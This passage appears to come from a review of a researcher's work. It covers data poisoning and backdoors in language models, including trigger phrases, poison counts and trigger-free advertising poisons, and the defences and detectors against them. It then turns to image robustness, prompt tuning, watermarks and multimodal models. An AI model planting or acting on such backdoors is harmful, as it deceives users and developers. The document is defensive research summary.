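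*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) argues that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pre-trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using proportionally more text for the larger ones. The poisoned documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

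Souly and colleagues got the same result with fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. When they raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They didn't test whether the pre-training backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

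All of these attacks used triggers, which probably explains much of why the share of poisoned data mattered so little. Clean data doesn't counteract a backdoor because it has no examples of the model behaving well when the trigger appears. AutoPoison uses no trigger, so every clean answer trains the model not to mention McDonald's. The share of poisoned data should therefore matter more for AutoPoison, and Souly's experiments don't show otherwise.

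Clean data can even help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes poisons that do almost nothing until they are mixed with clean data. In the main experiment, the researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 examples it produced contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model trained on these examples alone never answered in German. A copy trained on the same examples plus 100,000 clean number lists written for other users answered Michael in German 72% of the time, and never did so for anyone else. Extra training on the poison alone didn't have this effect.

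This experiment relies on hidden traits passing between copies of the same model, but the effect also appeared in an experiment that didn't. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user named Michael asked for a bird and got a bird name that had gone out of use since the 1830s. The model then answered Michael's unrelated questions in a 19th-century manner 8.1% of the time. After they added 20,000 examples in which other users got current bird names, the rate rose to 71.9%.

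Their explanation is that poison alone leaves the cause of the behaviour unclear. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (Michael), and the model tends to attribute the behaviour to the task, which is the more prominent of the two. Clean examples of the same task, without Michael and without the behaviour, rule that out and leave the name. Clarke and colleagues put this into a simple regression model. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the share of the behaviour that appears when the trigger is present is

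$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $q$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how strongly the model resists linking the poisoned outputs to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and $c$ is much larger. With the paper's illustrative values ($a = 50$, $c = 1{,}500$) and 5,000 poisoned examples, $L$ is about 0.03 with no clean data and about 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. If the clean data is unrelated ($q = 0$), $L$ stays at about 0.03 regardless of how much is added.

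The experiments broadly fit the formula. Replacing the clean number lists with general instruction data reduced the German answers to zero, as did removing the names, which left no trigger. Even with 100,000 clean examples, the attack needed a minimum number of poisons, about 500 for Qwen3-8B, which agrees with Souly's emphasis on the number of poisons. The formula doesn't explain why a very large amount of poison sometimes worked with no clean data. Another limitation is that most of the experiments used two small language models.

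Neither the number of poisoned examples nor their share of the data is enough to describe a poisoned dataset. For backdoors, the number is a better guide than the share, but the kind of clean data around the poisoned examples can matter just as much. None of these studies varied number and share separately for an attack like AutoPoison, which has no trigger and applies to every topic.

### Defences

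Most defences assume that there is a trigger to find or disable. Kim and Lee proposed one such defence in January 2026. The developer adds four made-up triggers to the training data, such as "mn", each paired with a string of random words. Training on these alongside the attacker's examples leads the model to treat the made-up triggers and the attacker's unknown trigger similarly. The developer then uses 128 clean examples to train the model to answer normally when the made-up triggers appear, and the attacker's trigger loses its effect as well.

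Kim and Lee tested this with four types of trigger and two planted behaviours, abuse and refusal. On Llama2-7B and Qwen3-8B, the attacks succeeded between 36% and 96% of the time without the defence and less than 4% with it. The defended models followed ordinary instructions less well than models trained on clean data, but in most settings no worse than undefended poisoned models. The number of made-up triggers also matters. On a smaller model, four worked well, but with six the attacks succeeded up to 97% of the time. All the tests used poisons with triggers, at a poison ratio of 20%. AutoPoison has no trigger to merge with the developer's own, so there is little reason to expect the method to stop it.

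*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) checks for poisons without triggers by comparing a fine-tuned model with the original. The first stage gives both models prompts from 141 tasks and picks the three tasks on which their next-word probabilities differ most. The second stage samples answers to those tasks and looks for words or phrases that appear in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the original's.

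The researchers tested the detector on 108 models with PoisonForge-style poison, and it identified the right task for 56. Many of the misses were attacks that had barely worked. Of the 53 attacks that succeeded at least 60% of the time, it caught 45, and it wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. An existing scanner that tries to reconstruct triggers flagged none of the 18 poisoned models it was tested on, which suggests that tools built for backdoors don't work on this kind of poisoning.

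The method needs access to the original model and a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one. When the researchers removed that task from the list, it passed 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. It would also very probably miss AutoPoison's advertising, which appeared in only 4% to 7% of answers in the 2026 rerun. Lowering the threshold that far wouldn't help, because ordinary words that a model picks up in fine-tuning can recur much more often. On clean models, one such word or phrase appeared in 49% of the answers to a task.

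An easier precaution is to calculate the training error on the instruction as well as the response. Developers often use only the response, so that the model learns to write answers and not questions. In PoisonForge, again without triggers, Sun and colleagues found that including the instruction cut average attack success from 38.6% to 17.7%. They think the extra text dilutes the poison's influence on the model. Some attacks still succeed, but developers can take this precaution without knowing anything about the attack.

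PoisonForge's results also seem to show a much stronger protection, which is to update the whole model during training. Attacks succeeded 43.1% of the time when the developer used LoRA, which saves computation by training only a small set of added parameters, and only 4.7% when the developer updated the whole model. However, the full updates used a learning rate (the size of each training step) ten times smaller. In the later *Localize-and-Detect* experiments, some attacks on fully updated models succeeded more than 60% of the time, and in the main set of 72 such models, all of those attacks were at the higher of the learning rates tested. Much of the apparent protection may therefore come from the smaller steps.

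## Work on robustness, watermarks, evaluation and multimodal models

Before working on poisoning, Shu used much the same mathematics to make image models more robust to distribution shift, such as changes in weather or artistic style.

### Training on computed worst cases

*Adversarial Differentiable Data Augmentation for Autonomous Systems* (2021), with Shu as first of four authors, is about predicting a car's steering angle from a photograph of the road. The training photographs all came from daytime driving in good weather. Developers often prepare a model for other conditions by adding altered copies of the training images, usually with randomly chosen alterations. Shu's group instead searched for the alterations that misled the model most and trained it on images altered that way.

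They used eight alterations: blur, noise, and shifts in red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness. A single number $\delta$ sets the strength of each one. Training then means solving

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{|\delta| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(T_\delta(x)),\, y\big) \Big]$$

Here $T_\delta(x)$ is the altered image, $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $y$ is the correct steering angle and $L$ is the error. The inner step uses projected gradient descent to find the $\delta$ that makes the error largest, and the outer step adjusts the model to reduce that error. Because one number changes the whole picture, the altered image looks as if it were taken with a bad camera or in odd lighting.

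Shu reports tests on three driving datasets, with about 10,000 training images from each. On unaltered test images, accuracy rose from 72.3% to 79.9% on the first dataset, from 89.1% to 92.4% on the second and from 95.2% to 97.6% on the third. The researchers also tested corruptions absent from the training data, including simulated snow, fog and motion blur. On these, the average error was between 48% and 62% of the original model's.

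Much of that improvement came simply from training on altered images. The original model had seen none, and a model trained on random settings of the same eight alterations cut the error to between 57% and 66%. Searching for the worst case cut it by a further two to nine percentage points, depending on the dataset. The tests used stored photographs and computer-generated weather, so they don't show how a car would steer on a snowy road. Shu was third author of a follow-up, *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-Based Steering*, which ML Anthology lists under 2021.

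Eight simple alterations can't reproduce every change of style, such as the difference between a photograph and a painting. In *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2020) instead searched for alterations to the network's internal features. Shu was again the first of four authors.

Each layer of an image network produces a set of channels, which are grids of numbers that roughly record where in the picture some pattern occurs. Earlier research had found that the mean and spread of these numbers carry much of a picture's style. The new method, adversarial batch normalization (AdvBN), changes both:

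$$f_{adv} = \delta_\sigma \cdot (f - \mu) + \delta_\mu \cdot \mu$$

In this formula, $f$ is a channel's values and $\mu$ is their mean. The factor $\delta_\sigma$ scales the spread, and $\delta_\mu$ scales the mean. When both equal 1, nothing changes. In the main experiments each factor could range from −0.1 to 2.1, so the search could reduce a channel's mean to zero or double it. The training objective is the one above with these two factors as $\delta$, plus the error on unaltered features, which keeps the network accurate on ordinary images.

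The researchers took ResNet-50, a standard image classifier that had already trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and trained its later layers for another 20 passes through the data. They then tested it on four altered versions of ImageNet:

| Test images | Standard training | Adversarial training on pixels | AdvBN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted (error score, lower is better) | 76.7 | 73.7 | 72.7 |
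| Instagram filters (accuracy) | 67.2% | 68.2% | 69.5% |
| Black-and-white sketches (accuracy) | 24.1% | 25.3% | 27.9% |
| Painting styles (accuracy) | 7.4% | 9.1% | 11.9% |

AdvBN helped on all four and also raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.1% to 77.0%. But the gains were modest, and the model still misclassified 88% of the painted images.

AdvBN also combined well with other methods. Adding it to AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each image, lowered the error score on corrupted images from 68.4 to 64.6. The benefit depended on the type of corruption. Under the strongest random noise, the error rate fell from 94% to 84%, but under the strongest motion blur, it rose from 71% to 80%. The paper warns practitioners not to assume that benchmark gains will carry over to their own data.

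### Test-time prompt tuning

Training on much larger and more varied data soon improved sketch recognition more than AdvBN had. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned images, recognised 33.4% of the same sketches without any training on ImageNet's labels, using a network of roughly similar design. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, CLIP scored 58.2%, much worse than ResNet-50. Fine-tuning CLIP for a particular task tends to damage its ability to handle unfamiliar images. In *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, Shu, Nie and colleagues (2022) therefore left the model unchanged and adjusted its text input. Shu was first of seven authors and did the work during the Nvidia internship.

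CLIP converts images and text into lists of numbers that it can compare. To classify a photograph, a user supplies a phrase for each possible class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the phrase closest to the image. The wording affects accuracy. Test-time prompt tuning adjusts the numbers that represent "a photo of a" for each image separately, without knowing the right answer:

1. Make 63 randomly cropped copies of the image and add the original.
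2. Classify all 64 with the standard prompt.
3. Keep the most confident 10% of the predictions, which tends to discard crops that have lost the object.
4. Average these predictions into one set of class probabilities $\tilde p$ and compute its entropy, $H = -\sum_k \tilde p_k \log \tilde p_k$, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes.
5. Change the prompt's numbers by one gradient step that lowers $H$, and classify the image with the new prompt.

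The entropy of the average is low only when the predictions are confident and agree. If CLIP assigns nearly all the probability to "dog" for one crop and to "cat" for another, the average is split almost evenly between the two and $H$ is high.

On four altered versions of ImageNet, the method raised the average accuracy of a mid-sized CLIP model by 3.6 percentage points, from 57.2% to 60.8%. The largest gain, 6.9 points, was on photographs chosen because an earlier classifier had got them wrong. Shu's CV gives the improvement as 5.6%, which probably refers to combining the method with CoOp, an older method of learning prompts. The combination reached 62.8%. CoOp needs 16 labelled training images for each ImageNet class, so 3.6 points is the fairer figure for a method whose main advantage is that it needs no labels.

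Even that figure depends on the comparison. Combining 80 hand-written prompts without tuning reached 59.4% and slightly beat test-time prompt tuning on sketches and artistic images. In a separate test on a smaller CLIP model, step 3, which discards bad crops, accounted for about half of the gain.

The method's main drawback is that it has to process 64 images and compute a gradient for every picture a user wants to classify. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, tuned the prompt once for a set of classes instead of once for every image. According to *A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2025), this made classification 25 times faster and cut memory use by a factor of 30.

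Others questioned whether the prompt needs tuning. *On the test-time zero-shot generalization of vision-language models* (2024) describes a method that uses only CLIP's final outputs for the altered copies, and reports that it was faster and more accurate. *Doubly Debiased Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that tuning on unlabelled images alone can produce confident wrong answers. This can happen because the gradient step in step 5 rewards agreement, and several crops can agree on the wrong class.

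### How much text a watermark needs

In 2023 Shu joined two larger projects in Goldstein's group, both on measuring what language models produce. The first was about watermarks, which let someone check whether a text came from a particular model. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) asked whether a watermark can still be detected after people rewrite the text. Shu was the fourth of ten authors.

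The watermark is a slight bias in the model's choice of words. Before the model picks each token, a random number generator, seeded with the previous token, marks a quarter of the vocabulary as "green". The software then raises the scores of the green tokens a little, so the model picks them more often. A reader is unlikely to notice. A detector that has the seeding rule can work out which tokens were green and count them, without access to the model. For a text of $T$ tokens, of which $s$ are green, it computes

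$$z = \frac{s - \gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)\,T}}$$

where $\gamma$ is the green share of the vocabulary, here 0.25. Ordinary text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green ones. A text with 80 would have a $z$ of 4.9, which should happen by chance less than once in a million texts.

Paraphrasing removes some of the green tokens, but people and models tend to reuse names and phrases from the original, and these keep part of the bias. If each token remains a fraction $\epsilon$ more likely to be green than chance, the detector needs about

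$$T = \frac{z^2(1-\gamma)}{\epsilon^2\,\gamma}$$

tokens. Halving the remaining bias therefore quadruples the amount of text needed. Suppose the detector may wrongly flag only one human text in 100,000, which requires a $z$ of about 4.3. A text that is 37.5% green would then need roughly 220 tokens, and one that is 31% green would need nearly 900.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested this by having GPT-3.5-turbo and a specialised paraphrasing model rewrite watermarked passages. Given 600 tokens, the detector still had a better than 90% chance of ranking a rewritten passage as more likely to be watermarked than a human-written one. They also asked 14 graduate students to remove the watermark while keeping the meaning, and offered gift certificates for the best attempts. The students removed it more effectively than the models, but the detector could still identify their versions after about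 800 tokens on average, at the false-alarm rate of one in 100,000.

That is around 600 words, which is fine for an essay but far longer than most of the material that motivated the study, such as social media spam and fake product reviews. A platform could perhaps pool many posts from one account. The result is also an average, so some rewritten texts would need more words. The students also didn't know the seeding rule, and knowing it would have made the watermark easier to remove.

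Kirchenbauer and colleagues compared watermarking with other ways to detect machine-written text. Storing everything a model writes and searching that archive worked as well as watermarking, or better, when a machine had paraphrased the text. Watermarking worked better when someone had pasted short machine-written pieces into a long human-written document.

Both approaches need the model's owner to cooperate, so neither would offer much protection against AutoPoison. An attacker can run an open model without a watermark, as Shu's group did when they used Llama-2 as the oracle. Even if the poisoned answers had a watermark, it wouldn't distinguish them from clean answers that were also written by a language model.

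Researchers have since proposed many other watermarks, and attention has partly shifted to whether companies can use them in practice. Reviews of that question include *SoK: Are Watermarks in LLMs Ready for Deployment?* (2025) and *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026).

### Evaluation without labels

The other 2023 project was about testing models without an answer key. Benchmarks usually need people to write or check the answers, and the questions can leak into a model's training data and inflate its score. *Bring Your Own Data!* (Jain, Saifullah and colleagues, 2023) proposed changing a text and measuring how much the model's output changes. Shu was fifth of nine authors.

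How much a model's output should change depends on what the evaluator is testing. If the evaluator adds "not" to "Paris is the capital of France", a model that has learned the fact should assign the new sentence a much lower probability. If the evaluator splits a word into unusual tokens, the meaning stays the same, so a good model's output should hardly change. Jain and colleagues designed tests of this general kind for factual knowledge, toxic language, use of distant context, and sensitivity to grammar and to tokenization errors. Where a similar human-labelled benchmark existed, the results correlated strongly with it.

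The tests can run on any text, including what users type into a deployed model, so they might catch planted behaviours that benchmarks miss. But someone still has to decide what to change and what to measure, and a test for toxicity wouldn't reveal a bias toward McDonald's. The strong correlations are also weak evidence about qualities for which no labelled benchmark exists, where the method would be most useful. Jain and colleagues present it as a complement to labelled tests. *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the leakage problem, cites their paper.

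Shu was also the third of six authors on *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, a 2024 workshop paper about how adversarial inputs can cause many kinds of unwanted behaviour in language models.

### xGen-MM (BLIP-3)

At Salesforce, Shu moved from testing models to building them. *BLIP-3* (Xue, Shu and colleagues, 2024) describes the xGen-MM models. Shu and Le Xue were joint first authors. The team released models with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters and also aimed to publish the training code and data, which few developers of comparable models had done.

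The models have three parts. An image encoder, SigLIP, turns a picture into numbers, a "token sampler" compresses them, and a language model from Microsoft's Phi-3 series processes the result along with the user's text. To preserve small print, the software cuts a large picture into as many as 12 pieces and adds a shrunken copy of the whole. SigLIP produces 729 image tokens for each piece and for the copy, and the sampler reduces each set to 128. Twelve pieces and the copy therefore take up 1,664 tokens of the language model's input instead of 9,477.

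Training had four stages, all with the usual objective of predicting the next text token:

| Stage | Data | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Basic pre-training | About 100 billion tokens of images and text | Connect pictures with language |
| High-resolution pre-training | Larger images, many containing text | Read documents and fine detail |
| Single-image instruction tuning | 3 million public examples | Follow requests about one picture |
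| Multi-image instruction tuning | Public examples with several images, plus some single-image ones | Compare and combine pictures |

The last stage greatly improved performance on questions about several images, raising the smaller model's score on one such benchmark from 51.9 to 69.6. Across 12 single-image benchmarks, the smaller model averaged 59.2, just ahead of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-vision at 58.8. The larger one averaged 62.0, level with OpenAI's GPT-4V from 2023 but behind the open Pixtral-12B at 64.9. These results were competitive for small open models at the time, but newer models have long since passed them.

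The current version of the report covers safety less than the original did. The original, from August 2024, included a model with extra safety training by direct preference optimization, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This training was meant to reduce invented details and harmful responses. The September 2025 revision contains no safety tuning, though it reports two benchmarks for invented details.

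The revision doesn't discuss poisoned data either, although Shu had by then co-written two papers on the subject. All 3 million single-image examples came from public datasets, the kind of source that worried Shu's group in 2023. The team also kept the image encoder fixed throughout training, and Shadowcast relies on an encoder that changes little. The encoder, SigLIP, is public, so an attacker could compute poisoned images for the exact encoder the victim uses.

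This doesn't show that anyone poisoned BLIP-3 or that an attack on it would be easy. The 200 poisons in the largest Shadowcast attacks would be only about 0.007% of 3 million examples. The token sampler might also weaken an attack aimed at the encoder.

Salesforce has since released BLIP3-o, a family of models that interpret and create images. Its developers used 60,000 examples generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o for instruction tuning, and report that the model quickly picked up GPT-4o's visual style.
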